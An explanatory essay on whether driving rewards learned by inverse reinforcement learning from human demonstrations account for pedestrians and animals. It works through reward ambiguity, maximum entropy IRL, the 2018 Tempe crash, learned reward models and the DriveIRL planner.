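# Whether driving rewards learned from demonstrations account for pedestrians and animals

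## How a reward for driving is learned from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from a record of what they did. In work on self-driving cars, the records are of human driving and are called demonstrations. The methods use them to produce a reward function, a formula that scores each driving situation or manoeuvre. The car's planning software searches for the manoeuvre with the highest score. (Some authors use a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.) The reward has to cover everyone the car may meet, including vulnerable road users, who are people not protected by a vehicle, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. It also has to cover animals, which appear only occasionally in recordings.

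*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a driver who always stops when a person crosses the road with two dogs. The recordings contain no dog on its own, since dogs near a road usually have someone with them. Four different rewards fit these recordings. All four give the same penalty for failing to stop for the person with the dogs, but they differ in what triggers it: a person, a person together with dogs, a person or a dog, or any object at all, including leaves and plastic bags.

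| What triggers the penalty | Person with two dogs | Dog alone | Person alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | stops | drives on | stops | drives on |
| A person together with dogs | stops | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| A person or a dog | stops | stops | stops | drives on |
| Any object | stops | stops | stops | stops |

The designers want the person-or-dog reward. A car with the person-only or person-with-dog reward drives at a lone dog without penalty. The any-object reward protects the dog but also makes the car brake for litter. Ordinary footage of a driver stopping for a pedestrian without a dog would rule out the person-with-dog reward, and footage of a driver running over a plastic bag would rule out the any-object reward. Only footage of a driver encountering a lone dog could distinguish the person-only reward from the person-or-dog reward, and nobody recorded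 any. Mahmud and colleagues add that collecting the missing scenes on purpose is often impractical or risky.

Many reward functions fit the same data equally well, a problem researchers call reward ambiguity. Here the ambiguity comes from a spurious correlation. Two things always occur together in the data, so no learning method can determine from the data alone which one matters.

### Rewards, features and policies

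IRL researchers usually describe driving as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans say that a car's states could be its possible locations and orientations, and its actions the control signals to the steering wheel and brake. On a street with people, the state also has to include where the people are.

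A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for the policy that maximises it over time. Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL instead starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward that best accounts for it.

Most of this work builds the reward out of features, measured quantities such as speed, braking force or distance to a pedestrian. Each feature has a weight, the number that multiplies it, and the reward is the weighted sum:

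R = w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

A negative weight marks something to avoid. A trajectory is the sequence of a vehicle's positions and speeds over a few seconds, and its reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment. The same formula therefore holds for a whole trajectory, where f is the sum of the features over those moments.

The weights are learned from demonstrations because nobody knows how to write them down, and showing someone how to drive is easier. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a driver trades off on a highway: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, keeping away from the curb, "staying far from any pedestrians", and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They could both drive, but did not believe they could state the right weights. In practice, they wrote, engineers adjust the weights by hand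 until the behaviour looks right.

It would be simpler to train a model to output the driver's recorded action for each recorded state, without learning a reward. This is the basic form of imitation learning. Abbeel and Ng objected that traffic differs every time, so a car that blindly repeats an expert's path soon meets a vehicle that was not there for the expert. In a simulated 128-by-128 grid with rewards in a few regions, their reward-learning method came close to the expert's performance after a few sampled trajectories. Methods that copied the expert needed far more.

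Arora and Doshi give a more general reason to prefer the reward. A small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while a reward carries over and at most needs extending to the new states. The lone dog is one such state. A copied policy was never fitted to it, so its output there is unpredictable. A reward with a dog feature gives that state a definite score, and an engineer can inspect the feature's weight before the car is deployed, though the weight may still be wrong. IRL also requires more than copying does, because the car must plan with the reward, and planning requires a model of how other road users will move.

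### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Abbeel and Ng searched for a policy whose average features match the expert's. Many policies can do that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the human's average features, take the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the most evenly spread one, with no preference that the matching does not require. The mathematics then fixes the form of the distribution:

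P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The model allows for a driver who sometimes takes the second-best option, since that option still has some probability.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on route choice. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and described each road by type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the quickest route. The learned weights apply only to these road features, so they don't account for pedestrians or animals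 that might be crossing.

Going from routes to manoeuvres makes Z impossible to compute, because a car can move in infinitely many ways. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the full sum with a sum over a short list of candidates. From the start of each recorded five-second stretch, their program generates about 30 smooth curves that end in the same lane or a neighbouring one, at speeds up to 5 metres per second above or below the present speed. It then simulates the car following each curve on a copy of the road. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths unless the car leaves them too little room, when a standard car-following model slows them down.

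Each candidate now has a set of features: speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, collision, and the braking it forces on others. With the current weights, its probability is its share of the total:

P(τᵢ) = exp(w·f(τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·f(τⱼ))

The last step corrects the weights. The program averages the candidates' features, counting each candidate by its probability, and subtracts the result from the features of what the human did:

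gradient = f(τ_human) − Σᵢ P(τᵢ) f(τᵢ)

It adds up these gaps over all recorded scenes, moves the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. If the human braked more gently than the model predicts, the weight on hard braking falls. When the gaps close, the recorded driving is as probable as this kind of reward can make it. Because each driver supplied only 35 training stretches, Huang and colleagues also added a small penalty on large weights to keep them from fitting the quirks of a few examples.

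In a simplified example, a pedestrian is crossing and the car can stop or drive on. Stopping has a value of 1 for delay and 0 for passing close to the pedestrian, while driving on has 0 and 1. Both weights start at −1, so both options have a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.5, and the expected features are 0.5 and 0.5. The human driver stopped, so the demonstrated features are 1 and 0. Subtracting the expected features gives +0.5 for delay and −0.5 for passing close. With a step size of 1, adding these differences changes the weights to −0.5 and −1.5, and the probability of stopping rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The update also weakens the penalty on delay, which has to be strengthened again by other scenes where the road is empty and the driver keeps going.

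The pedestrian feature can be split into one feature for a person and one for a dog. If the two always appear together in the record, the gap is the same for both features at every step, so their weights change by the same amount. Weights that start equal therefore end equal, each with half of the penalty. A lone dog or a lone person then counts half as much as the pair, although no driver in the record showed any sign of caring less about people without dogs.

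The maximum entropy principle does not prevent this. It selects a distribution over trajectories given the features and the data, but adds no information about scenes missing from the data. Abbeel and Ng proved that when the learner's average features match the demonstrator's, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true reward weights. Ziebart and colleagues adopt this guarantee. But the proof assumes that the learner faces the same decision problem as the demonstrator, and a street with a stray dog is a different problem if no demonstrator encountered one.

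The method is still used in its 2008 form, for example in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). It can also learn rewards that are not weighted sums of features. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the gradient for a reward of any form. This gradient replaces the features with the rates at which the reward changes with each of its parameters, and the learner still compares the average over the demonstrations with the average expected under the model. A neural network reward lacks the short list of weights that makes a linear reward easy to inspect.

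### Learning from ranked trajectories

Real drivers tailgate, and some of them roll through stop signs. Instead of treating every recording as an example to follow, an engineer can collect ranked trajectories, pairs with a mark saying which of the two is better. Both members of a pair may be poor driving. Mahmud and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Daniel Brown and others, which gives the probability of the whole set of rankings, D, if R were the true reward:

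P(D | R) = Π exp(βR(τ⁺)) / [exp(βR(τ⁺)) + exp(βR(τ⁻))]

In each pair, τ⁺ is the better trajectory and τ⁻ the worse one, and Π multiplies the terms for all pairs together. Each term is the maximum entropy formula applied to just two candidates, with an added number β that sets how far to trust the rankings. When β is 0, every ranking has a probability of 0.5, whatever the reward. When β is 1, a reward that puts the better trajectory 2 points ahead gives the ranking a probability of 0.88. As β grows, any reward that misorders even one pair becomes practically impossible. To turn the probability of all the rankings into a belief about rewards, the method multiplies it by a prior, which is how plausible each reward was before the data were considered.

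Learning from rankings reduces the need for good drivers, but it does not supply scenes missing from the demonstrations. Suppose one car stops for the person with two dogs and another drives on. All four rewards in the table rank this pair correctly and by the same margin, so the formula gives the ranking the same probability under each reward. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the rewards. Only the prior or another source of information could do so, such as the human checks on the reward's reasons that Mahmud and colleagues propose.

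### Where a pedestrian can drop out

A car can fail to slow for someone even if its reward is good. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's work into seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors and recognition software produce a description of the surroundings, the robot uses this description to decide what to do, and controllers carry out the decision. Newer systems often merge these stages into one trained model, but the robot still has to do all three jobs. A learned reward is part of the thinking stage, and it can use only the description that the seeing stage produces.

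If the perception software misses a pedestrian or labels the person as something else, the pedestrian feature stays at zero and adds nothing to the reward, whatever its weight.

A learned reward can also omit pedestrians that perception reports correctly, if none of its features represents people. This is true of both driving studies above. Abbeel and Ng named pedestrians among the things that drivers care about, but the features in their driving simulator record only the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. Huang and colleagues took their data from 640 metres of US 101, a highway in the Los Angeles area, and their features cover vehicles, curbs and comfort. These features are reasonable for a highway, but no amount of further training could make rewards built on them account for pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng also showed that the learner's shortfall against the expert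 can grow in proportion to the largest amount of true reward, in any state, that the features fail to express. If the features omit pedestrians, that amount is the true penalty for hitting one.

A learned reward can also include a feature for pedestrians or animals but give it too little weight. The weights depend on how the demonstrator drives, as Abbeel and Ng showed by driving their simulator in five styles for two minutes each. The learned collision weight was −0.077 when the driver avoided collisions, +0.234 when the driver deliberately rammed other cars, and 0.009, close to zero, when the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all traffic. Even a careful driver can mislead the method. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a person knew less than the method assumes, it may infer that the person did not value an outcome they failed to bring about only because they lacked information.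 For example, a driver may pass close to a child hidden behind a parked van. If the method has the child's position from a roof-mounted sensor, it may infer that the driver does not mind passing close to children.

Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at −10 by hand because the model then matched human driving better than when it learned that weight, like the others, from the drivers.

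The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much can go wrong before any weight in the reward matters. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division, a modified Volvo SUV, struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

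| Seconds before impact | The system's label for the woman | Its prediction of her path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; outside the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
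| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The SUV's sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary. Even a reward with a well-chosen weight on hitting pedestrians would not have helped, because the software had not identified a pedestrian. A weight on hitting any object would have had no effect until the last second and a half, because until then the software predicted that she would stay out of the SUV's path.

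By then, Uber's rules also restricted how the car could brake. Uber limited the system's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how abruptly the braking could build up. Within those limits, an SUV at that speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from her 2.6 seconds before impact and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds, when the system first recognised an emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, during which the human operator was supposed to take over. If a crash was still unavoidable after the pause, the system would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

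The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can no longer avoid a collision.

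## The view that good data will teach the reward about pedestrians

One response to omissions like Uber's failure to allow for jaywalkers is to hand-code less and learn more from recorded driving. On this view, a learned reward fails to account for pedestrians because the recordings include too few encounters with them, and more and better examples would fix it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, argue for learning the reward from demonstrations on city streets. They say that hand-written rules become hard to maintain and start to conflict as engineers cover more situations. They also say that setting a reward's weights by hand is laborious, and that the result may not match what people want, because human driving is full of "hard-to-specify nuances" in speed, comfort and the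 risks a driver will accept. The group includes all three people who wrote the US 101 highway study.

Research on pedestrians gives this view some support. Traffic engineers often measure danger by time to collision, the seconds left before two road users would meet if both kept to their predicted paths. *Modelling the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles when Interacting with Pedestrians in Jaywalking*, by Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, lists thresholds used in earlier studies. Several studies of intersections with traffic lights count an encounter as a conflict below 1.5 seconds. A study of intersections without lights treats anything above 2.5 seconds as safe, while a study of roads in four Indian cities puts the pedestrian at high risk below 3.6 seconds. An engineer who had to choose one number for a rule could find support for any of these.

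Tuning is also difficult because the reward is a weighted sum. Suppose a car crawls past everyone on the pavement, and the engineer raises the penalty on delay to speed it up. That penalty now counts for more relative to every other term, so the car also follows other vehicles more closely and brakes later at junctions. When the engineer adjusts the weights for following distance and braking to correct this, the car's behaviour near pedestrians changes again. Inverse reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights together to fit all the recorded scenes.

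Maximum entropy IRL can learn a penalty for collisions from recordings that contain no collisions, because it compares the driver's trajectory with alternatives the driver did not choose, some of which would have hit someone.

### Learning from encounters with pedestrians

Orfanou, Toettel and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Automated Vehicle’s Driving Policy in the Vicinity of Pedestrians*, applied maximum entropy IRL to encounters staged in virtual reality. They hoped a data-driven model would reveal variables that fixed formulas leave out. The FZI research centre in Karlsruhe ran the experiment. A person wearing a headset tried to cross a simulated copy of a real street while a simulated car approached from the left. Either a human with a steering wheel and pedals or automated driving software controlled the car. The system recorded the positions and speeds of the pedestrian and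 the car ten times a second. Orfanou and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

They described each moment by three features and used a clustering algorithm to divide these into levels: two for speed, two for speed difference and three for distance. This gives 12 possible states. The car could keep its speed, accelerate smoothly or harshly, or brake smoothly or harshly. IRL then gave each level a weight, and the reward of a state is the sum of its three weights.

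| Feature | Levels | Level with the highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | below or above 10.6 km/h | lower |
| Difference between the car's and the pedestrian's speed | below or above 10.5 km/h | higher |
| Gap between them | 4.2–11.8 m, 11.8–19.5 m, 19.5–33.1 m | largest |

(The paper labels the speed levels in metres per second, but they fit its summary statistics only as kilometres per hour.)

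The smallest of the three gaps received the lowest weight. Orfanou and colleagues conclude that when a pedestrian wants to cross, drivers slow down and keep their distance, but would rather hold a reasonable speed than brake as hard as they can. These preferences are sensible, and nobody specified them in advance.

The data limit how the weights can be interpreted. The car's median speed was about 2 km/h, so it was nearly stationary for much of the record. Maximum entropy IRL gives high rewards to states where the demonstrator spends a lot of time, so the weight on low speed may partly reflect a car standing still. The car and the pedestrian never came closer than about 4.3 metres, so the reward has no value for a car one metre from a person. The reward represents a pedestrian only by speed and distance, so a child and an adult count the same.

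The jaywalking study uses the same virtual-reality set-up. Software drives the car, and the pedestrian crosses at an unmarked place. Orfanou and colleagues replaced the three features with time to collision alone, divided into seven states from under half a second to over four seconds. The learned reward rose with time to collision, as it should. But a reward with only one feature cannot represent a trade-off between the pedestrian's safety and the car's delay, and capturing subtle trade-offs was the reason for learning from data. Because the demonstrator was software, the learned reward describes how that software already behaved and includes no human driver's judgement about pedestrians. Neither study tested its reward by having a car drive with it.

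Both Athens studies treat the pedestrian as an external object that the car reacts to, although real pedestrians also watch the car and decide whether to go. *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024) models both in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore with multi-agent adversarial IRL, which learns one reward for vehicles and another for pedestrians. The method is adversarial because a second network learns to tell simulated trajectories from recorded ones, and training continues until it can no longer do so reliably. Simulated vehicles and pedestrians then learned to act on these rewards, and the researchers compared the simulated braking, accelerating and swerving with the recordings.

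Vehicles and pedestrians competed most in Las Vegas and least in Singapore. Yielding to pedestrians reduced the competition. A supporter of learning from data can take the difference between cities as evidence that local recordings contain customs no general rule would capture. It also means that a reward learned in Las Vegas will reflect how vehicles there behave around pedestrians, good or bad.

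### A planner for city streets

Huang and colleagues' 2022 planner learns from ordinary traffic. They used about 10,000 of the 104,000 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds 570 hours of driving. As in the highway study, the learned reward scores a short list of candidate trajectories. Here there are 10 to 30, ranging from stopping to accelerating to the speed limit. This time, a neural network predicts how up to ten surrounding road users would move if the car followed each candidate.

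The prediction network handles vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with separate components, and it also receives the positions of nearby crosswalks. The reward uses much less of this information. Four of its seven features describe the car's own motion: speed relative to the limit, forward acceleration, jerk and sideways acceleration. Two measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and to the nearest vehicle alongside. The last counts collisions with any road user, with the same weight for a truck, a cyclist or a child. A pedestrian can therefore affect the score only through the collision feature, so the reward penalises passing 20 centimetres from someone no more than passing at three metres.

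Because of how the feature counts collisions, hitting a pedestrian can even count for less than hitting a car. The feature adds up the tenths of a second during which the car's outline would overlap someone else's if the two could pass through each other. If a five-metre car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a pedestrian who is standing still and takes up half a metre of road, the outlines overlap for about half a second, or five or six counts. If the same car, at the same speed, runs into the back of another five-metre car moving at 5 metres per second, they overlap for two seconds, or 20 counts.

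Huang and colleagues also removed some of the scenes in which drivers wait for people. They were interested in decisions such as changing lanes, so before training the reward they dropped every stretch in which the car averaged less than 3 metres per second, and some in which it could not change lanes. This left about 10,600 of 113,600 training examples. These could still include a car braking from high speed for a pedestrian, but not one standing at a crosswalk while someone crosses.

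In 2,246 test scenes, the best of the planner's three top-scoring trajectories ended on average 2.78 metres from where the recorded car was five seconds later. A planner built from standard traffic formulas missed by 7.59 metres, though it had only one attempt per scene. Learned weights also came closer to human driving than weights set by an expert, which supports the claim that hand-tuning misses something about how people drive. These results are weaker evidence about pedestrians, because the test measures similarity to the recorded driver, which is what IRL trains for. Huang and colleagues give no separate results for scenes with pedestrians. They compared each plan with a recording, so the car's actions could not change what happened next (an open-loop test), and they left safety-critical situations to future work. Other planners, such as DriveIRL, rely less on a learned collision penalty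 because a hand-written safety check discards dangerous trajectories first.

### Reward models that copy rules

Many recent research systems use a large neural network to turn camera images directly into a trajectory. Developers can train a second network, called a reward model, to score trajectories. They use the scores to choose among candidates or to train the driving network further by reinforcement learning. The labels on the reward model's training examples are the best clue to what it has learned about pedestrians.

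Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *IRL-VLA*, trained a "reward world model" that uses camera images and a proposed trajectory to predict eight scores, including ones for collisions, progress, traffic lights and comfort. They describe the method as inverse reinforcement learning, but the scores it learns to predict come from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark whose simulator calculates them with hand-written rules. The labels include a score for collisions in which the car was at fault, but none specific to pedestrians or cyclists. The network can learn no more about pedestrians and cyclists than those rules contain.

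After reinforcement learning with this reward, the driving model's overall score rose from 74.4 to 74.9. Its progress score rose from 83.9 to 96.2, while its no-collision score fell from 98.3 to 96.9. With only 136 evaluation scenes, both the extra collisions and the half-point overall gain may be noise. Jiang and colleagues do not break the collisions down by road user.

*Driving on Registers* (2026) also trains a network to predict NAVSIM's scores, and lets the user change the weight on each score after training. A developer who wants a more careful car can raise the weights on the safety scores, but none of the scores is specific to pedestrians.

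A reward model that learns to copy a rule is useful because it can work from camera images alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DriveReward* that the rules themselves need the exact position of everything around the car, which is expensive to label. Their reward model is a small vision-language model (a network that processes images and text) trained on about 200,000 examples. Ordinary recordings contain few dangerous manoeuvres, so Chen and colleagues added trajectories that the human driver did not take, including ones that end in a crash.

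The collision labels again come from NAVSIM's rules. A larger AI model wrote explanations of the scores, using marks drawn on the images. The marks that Chen and colleagues describe show collisions with vehicles. The larger model also judged whether each trajectory was legal, but it checked only for red lights and solid lane lines, so a car that drives over a crosswalk in front of a waiting pedestrian can get the full legality score.

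On 5,000 test examples, the reward model judged safety correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best general-purpose model not trained on the task. Chen and colleagues do not say how often it was right about pedestrians. They also used the reward to train a driving model and tested that model in closed loop, where the car's actions affect what it meets next. The driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, but training directly on the rules raised it to 55.0. The best score, 57.1, came from combining the rules with the reward model's judgements of legality and of whether the car followed its navigation instructions. The learned reward was therefore useful as a supplement to the rules, and as a substitute where nobody could compute them, but it didn't improve on the rules for safety.

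### Learning from people's preferences

Human preferences could supply what the rules leave out. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators see two simulated drives and choose the more ethically appropriate one. The reward model learns from their choices with the same formula as for ranked trajectories, with β set to 1. Each label records the annotator's choice but not the reason, so rejecting a drive because the car passed too close to a child produces the same label as rejecting it for cutting a corner. With enough varied pairs, the network may be able to learn to distinguish these cases. But if children appear only beside adults in the pairs, the same ambiguity arises as with the person and the dogs.

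*Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses a different human signal, the moment when a person takes over from the automated system. Training lowers the score of the car's actions in the six seconds before a takeover and treats the human driving afterwards as a good example. This helps neglected road users because a car that drives too close to pedestrians will prompt takeovers that can correct it. But the takeover does not show which road user prompted it, and the method needs an attentive supervisor, which the car in Tempe did not have.

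Some preference data come partly from other AI models. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a model to pick the better of two trajectories, using automatically assigned labels for one type of case and GPT-5's labels for the other. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests driving scores on 862 pairs from the DriveCritic project that GPT-4 labelled and people checked. It leaves out pairs without a clear preference, some of which may have involved the subtle trade-offs that, on this view, only human examples can convey. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that driving depends more on relative preferences than on absolute scores, but it builds its reward from rule-based scores and sorts trajectories into groups by cut-offs on that reward.

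Chen and colleagues doubt that preferences alone are enough. They think driving has explicit standards, such as not colliding, that a reward model should learn directly.

### Ratings of rare scenes

The self-driving company Waymo has collected human ratings for scenes that a car rarely meets. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flock of birds on the road. A rule that calculates collisions needs the position and future path of each object, which are impractical to obtain for a flock. A person watching the video can still judge whether the car should slow down. For animals in particular, this is a good reason to learn from people's judgements instead of from a formula.

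The dataset assigns each scene to one of 11 categories. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own categories, while animals share one with furniture, broken glass and flooded roads. For each rated scene, raters choose three different trajectories from a short list and score them from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and take off 2 points each for a safety fault, a late reaction or a broken law, and 1 point each for needless braking or inefficient driving. Taken literally, the rules deduct the same 2 points for a near miss as for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits someone will often have reacted late and broken the law as well, which lowers its score to 4, and raters may deduct more when several faults combine.

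Xu and colleagues turn these ratings into a score for any new trajectory. A trajectory close to one of the rated ones receives its rating, and the score falls as the distance grows, but never below 4. Running someone over and taking a wrong turn can therefore both score 4. If the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second or more, a car can also be up to 7.2 metres too far forward after five seconds and still receive its full rating. That may be enough to put the car on the crosswalk instead of in front of it.

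These details matter for the reward because developers train on this score. The driving model Poutine, which used the score as its reward in reinforcement learning, reached 7.99, the highest of the six systems that Xu and colleagues compare in detail. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward matches the evaluation metric. However, the two systems also used different training data, and Poutine had the advantage of being evaluated on the same score it was trained on.

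Although every scene has a category, Xu and colleagues report only overall results for these systems. *HERMES* (2026) gives separate scores for all 11 categories, including pedestrians and cyclists, so results can be broken down by category.

### What an average score can hide

Critics of this view can object that a car can score well on average while ignoring a whole class of road users. Imagine a test with 1,000 scenes, in 20 of which the car has to stop for a pedestrian. One reward model produces a car that scores 0 in those 20 scenes and 90 in the rest, for an average of 88.2. Another produces a slightly clumsier car that stops for every pedestrian and scores 88 in every scene. A developer who chooses by average score would choose the first car, which hits pedestrians. The result from Jiang and colleagues is a milder case of this problem, with a higher overall score but a lower collision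 score.

Supporters can reply that the problem is the test and the sample, and that better data can correct both. Waymo's categories show where a model is weak, and added failures like those in *DriveReward* give the model examples of what to avoid. If developers find that a model does badly with cyclists, they can collect more scenes with cyclists and train it again. Uber's designers, by contrast, had to think of people crossing outside a crosswalk before they could write a rule for them.

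The reply works for road users that have a category, but Waymo's categories would not show whether a car avoids furniture while neglecting animals, and they don't separate out children or wheelchair users. Even a perfect score in every category cannot show how the car would respond to a lone dog if every dog in the test walks beside its owner.

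## The view that the safety part should be written by hand

A rule can cover a lone dog even if nobody has ever recorded one. "Do not drive into anything on the road" applies to a dog, a child and a wheelchair user without an example of each. Some engineers therefore have the car learn only comfortable, considerate driving from people, such as how briskly to pull away and how much room to leave, because these are hard to describe. They handwrite the part about not hitting anyone, because it is easy to state and mistakes can cause serious harm.

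Engineers can fix the weight on collisions by hand and let the program learn the other weights, but a large enough reward for speed can still outweigh the collision penalty. They can instead write a safety filter, which discards dangerous trajectories before the learned reward ranks the rest, so a high reward for speed can't cause a discarded trajectory to be chosen.

Even IRL specialists sometimes set safety weights by hand. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 in their highway study. They scaled each feature so that its largest value in the data was 1, so a candidate with the highest collision count loses 10 points. Under the maximum entropy formula, this makes it about 22,000 times less probable than an otherwise identical candidate with no collision. They fixed the weight for accuracy rather than safety. Data from drivers who never crash show that the weight should be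 strongly negative, but not how strongly.

### DriveIRL

The self-driving company Motional built a planner called DriveIRL around a safety filter. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the first IRL planner to drive a real car in dense city traffic. They wanted to focus learning on details such as speed and clearance, and used simpler hand-written modules for the rest. The planner generates candidate trajectories, filters them for safety and scores those that remain.

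The planner starts with 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. Each follows the planned route at a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to speeding up at 1.5. Because every candidate leads back to the route, the planner mainly chooses a speed. It can stop for a pedestrian, but it has no candidate that swerves around one.

The filter then calculates what would happen if the car followed a candidate for one second and then braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, while every other vehicle braked at 3.5. It discards the candidate if the car would come within 1.5 metres of the road user ahead, so the car should always have a safe way to stop. By these numbers, a car travelling at a steady 10 metres per second needs a gap of about 21 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed, and about 35 metres behind something standing still.

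This check suits a queue of traffic. Phan-Minh and colleagues state an assumption about how vehicles will brake but none about how pedestrians will move. While a pedestrian is still on the kerb, the check has no effect because nobody is ahead of the car. Once that person is standing in the lane 20 metres ahead, only candidates that brake firmly straight away can pass the check.

A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining candidates using six hand-designed features. It is trained with maximum entropy IRL, like the reward in the highway study.

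| Feature | What it measures | Can a pedestrian change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Seconds until the car would hit another road user, up to 4 | Yes |
| Following information | The car's speed, and the distance and speed of the road user ahead | Only when directly ahead |
| Maximum jerk | The most abrupt change in acceleration | No |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | The sharpest cornering | No |
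| Link to past motion | How smoothly the plan continues the last second of driving | No |
| Speed limit | How closely the car keeps to the limit | No |

The planner receives each road user's type and the position of every crosswalk, but none of its features is specific to pedestrians, and they do not distinguish a child from a truck at the same distance and speed. Pedestrians affect the plan mainly through time to collision, which the planner calculates by assuming that they will keep their present speed and direction. It therefore predicts that a child standing at the kerb will stay there, and the features are the same as if the child were absent. Human drivers often slow down for such a child, but the network cannot learn to do so from these features.

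The training data consist of 182,032 scenarios from Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, or about 556 hours in all. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted to teach the car to follow traffic, so they removed lane changes. They tagged scenarios by whether the car turned, stopped, drove slowly, crossed an intersection, followed closely or approached a stopped vehicle, but had no tag for pedestrians. The car stood still throughout 29.4% of the scenarios, largely because of traffic jams or pedestrians, but the tag for these scenarios does not distinguish between the two causes. When they tried repeating rare scenarios to give them more influence, they could do so for turns and close following but not for pedestrians.

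### What the collision rates count

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested DriveIRL in closed loop for ten seconds per scenario, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. They used 3,000 scenarios to compare planners and 1,000 to test the effect of removing parts of the model.

| Planner | Scenarios | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with the filter | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| DriveIRL without the filter | 3,000 | 0.003 |
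| Rule-based car-following model | 3,000 | 0.005 |
| Constant speed | 3,000 | 0.161 |
| Complete learned model | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Model without time to collision | 1,000 | 0.055 |
| Model trained with unsafe examples kept | 1,000 | 0.036 |

The filter reduced collisions from about nine to about three in 3,000 scenarios, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even without the filter, the learned reward did slightly better than the rule-based planner.

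Hand-written safety checks mattered more during training. The training program normally removes candidate trajectories that may be unsafe, then replaces each human trajectory with the most similar remaining candidate. When Phan-Minh and colleagues left the unsafe candidates in, the model learned from some of them, and collisions rose from about 1 to 36 in 1,000 scenarios. Removing time to collision, a hand-designed feature, raised them to 55. These results support having people choose which features the model uses and which examples it learns from.

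However, they are not evidence about pedestrians, because Phan-Minh and colleagues define the collision rate as how often the car hit a vehicle in front of it. A planner could run over a pedestrian in any of these scenarios without raising the rate.

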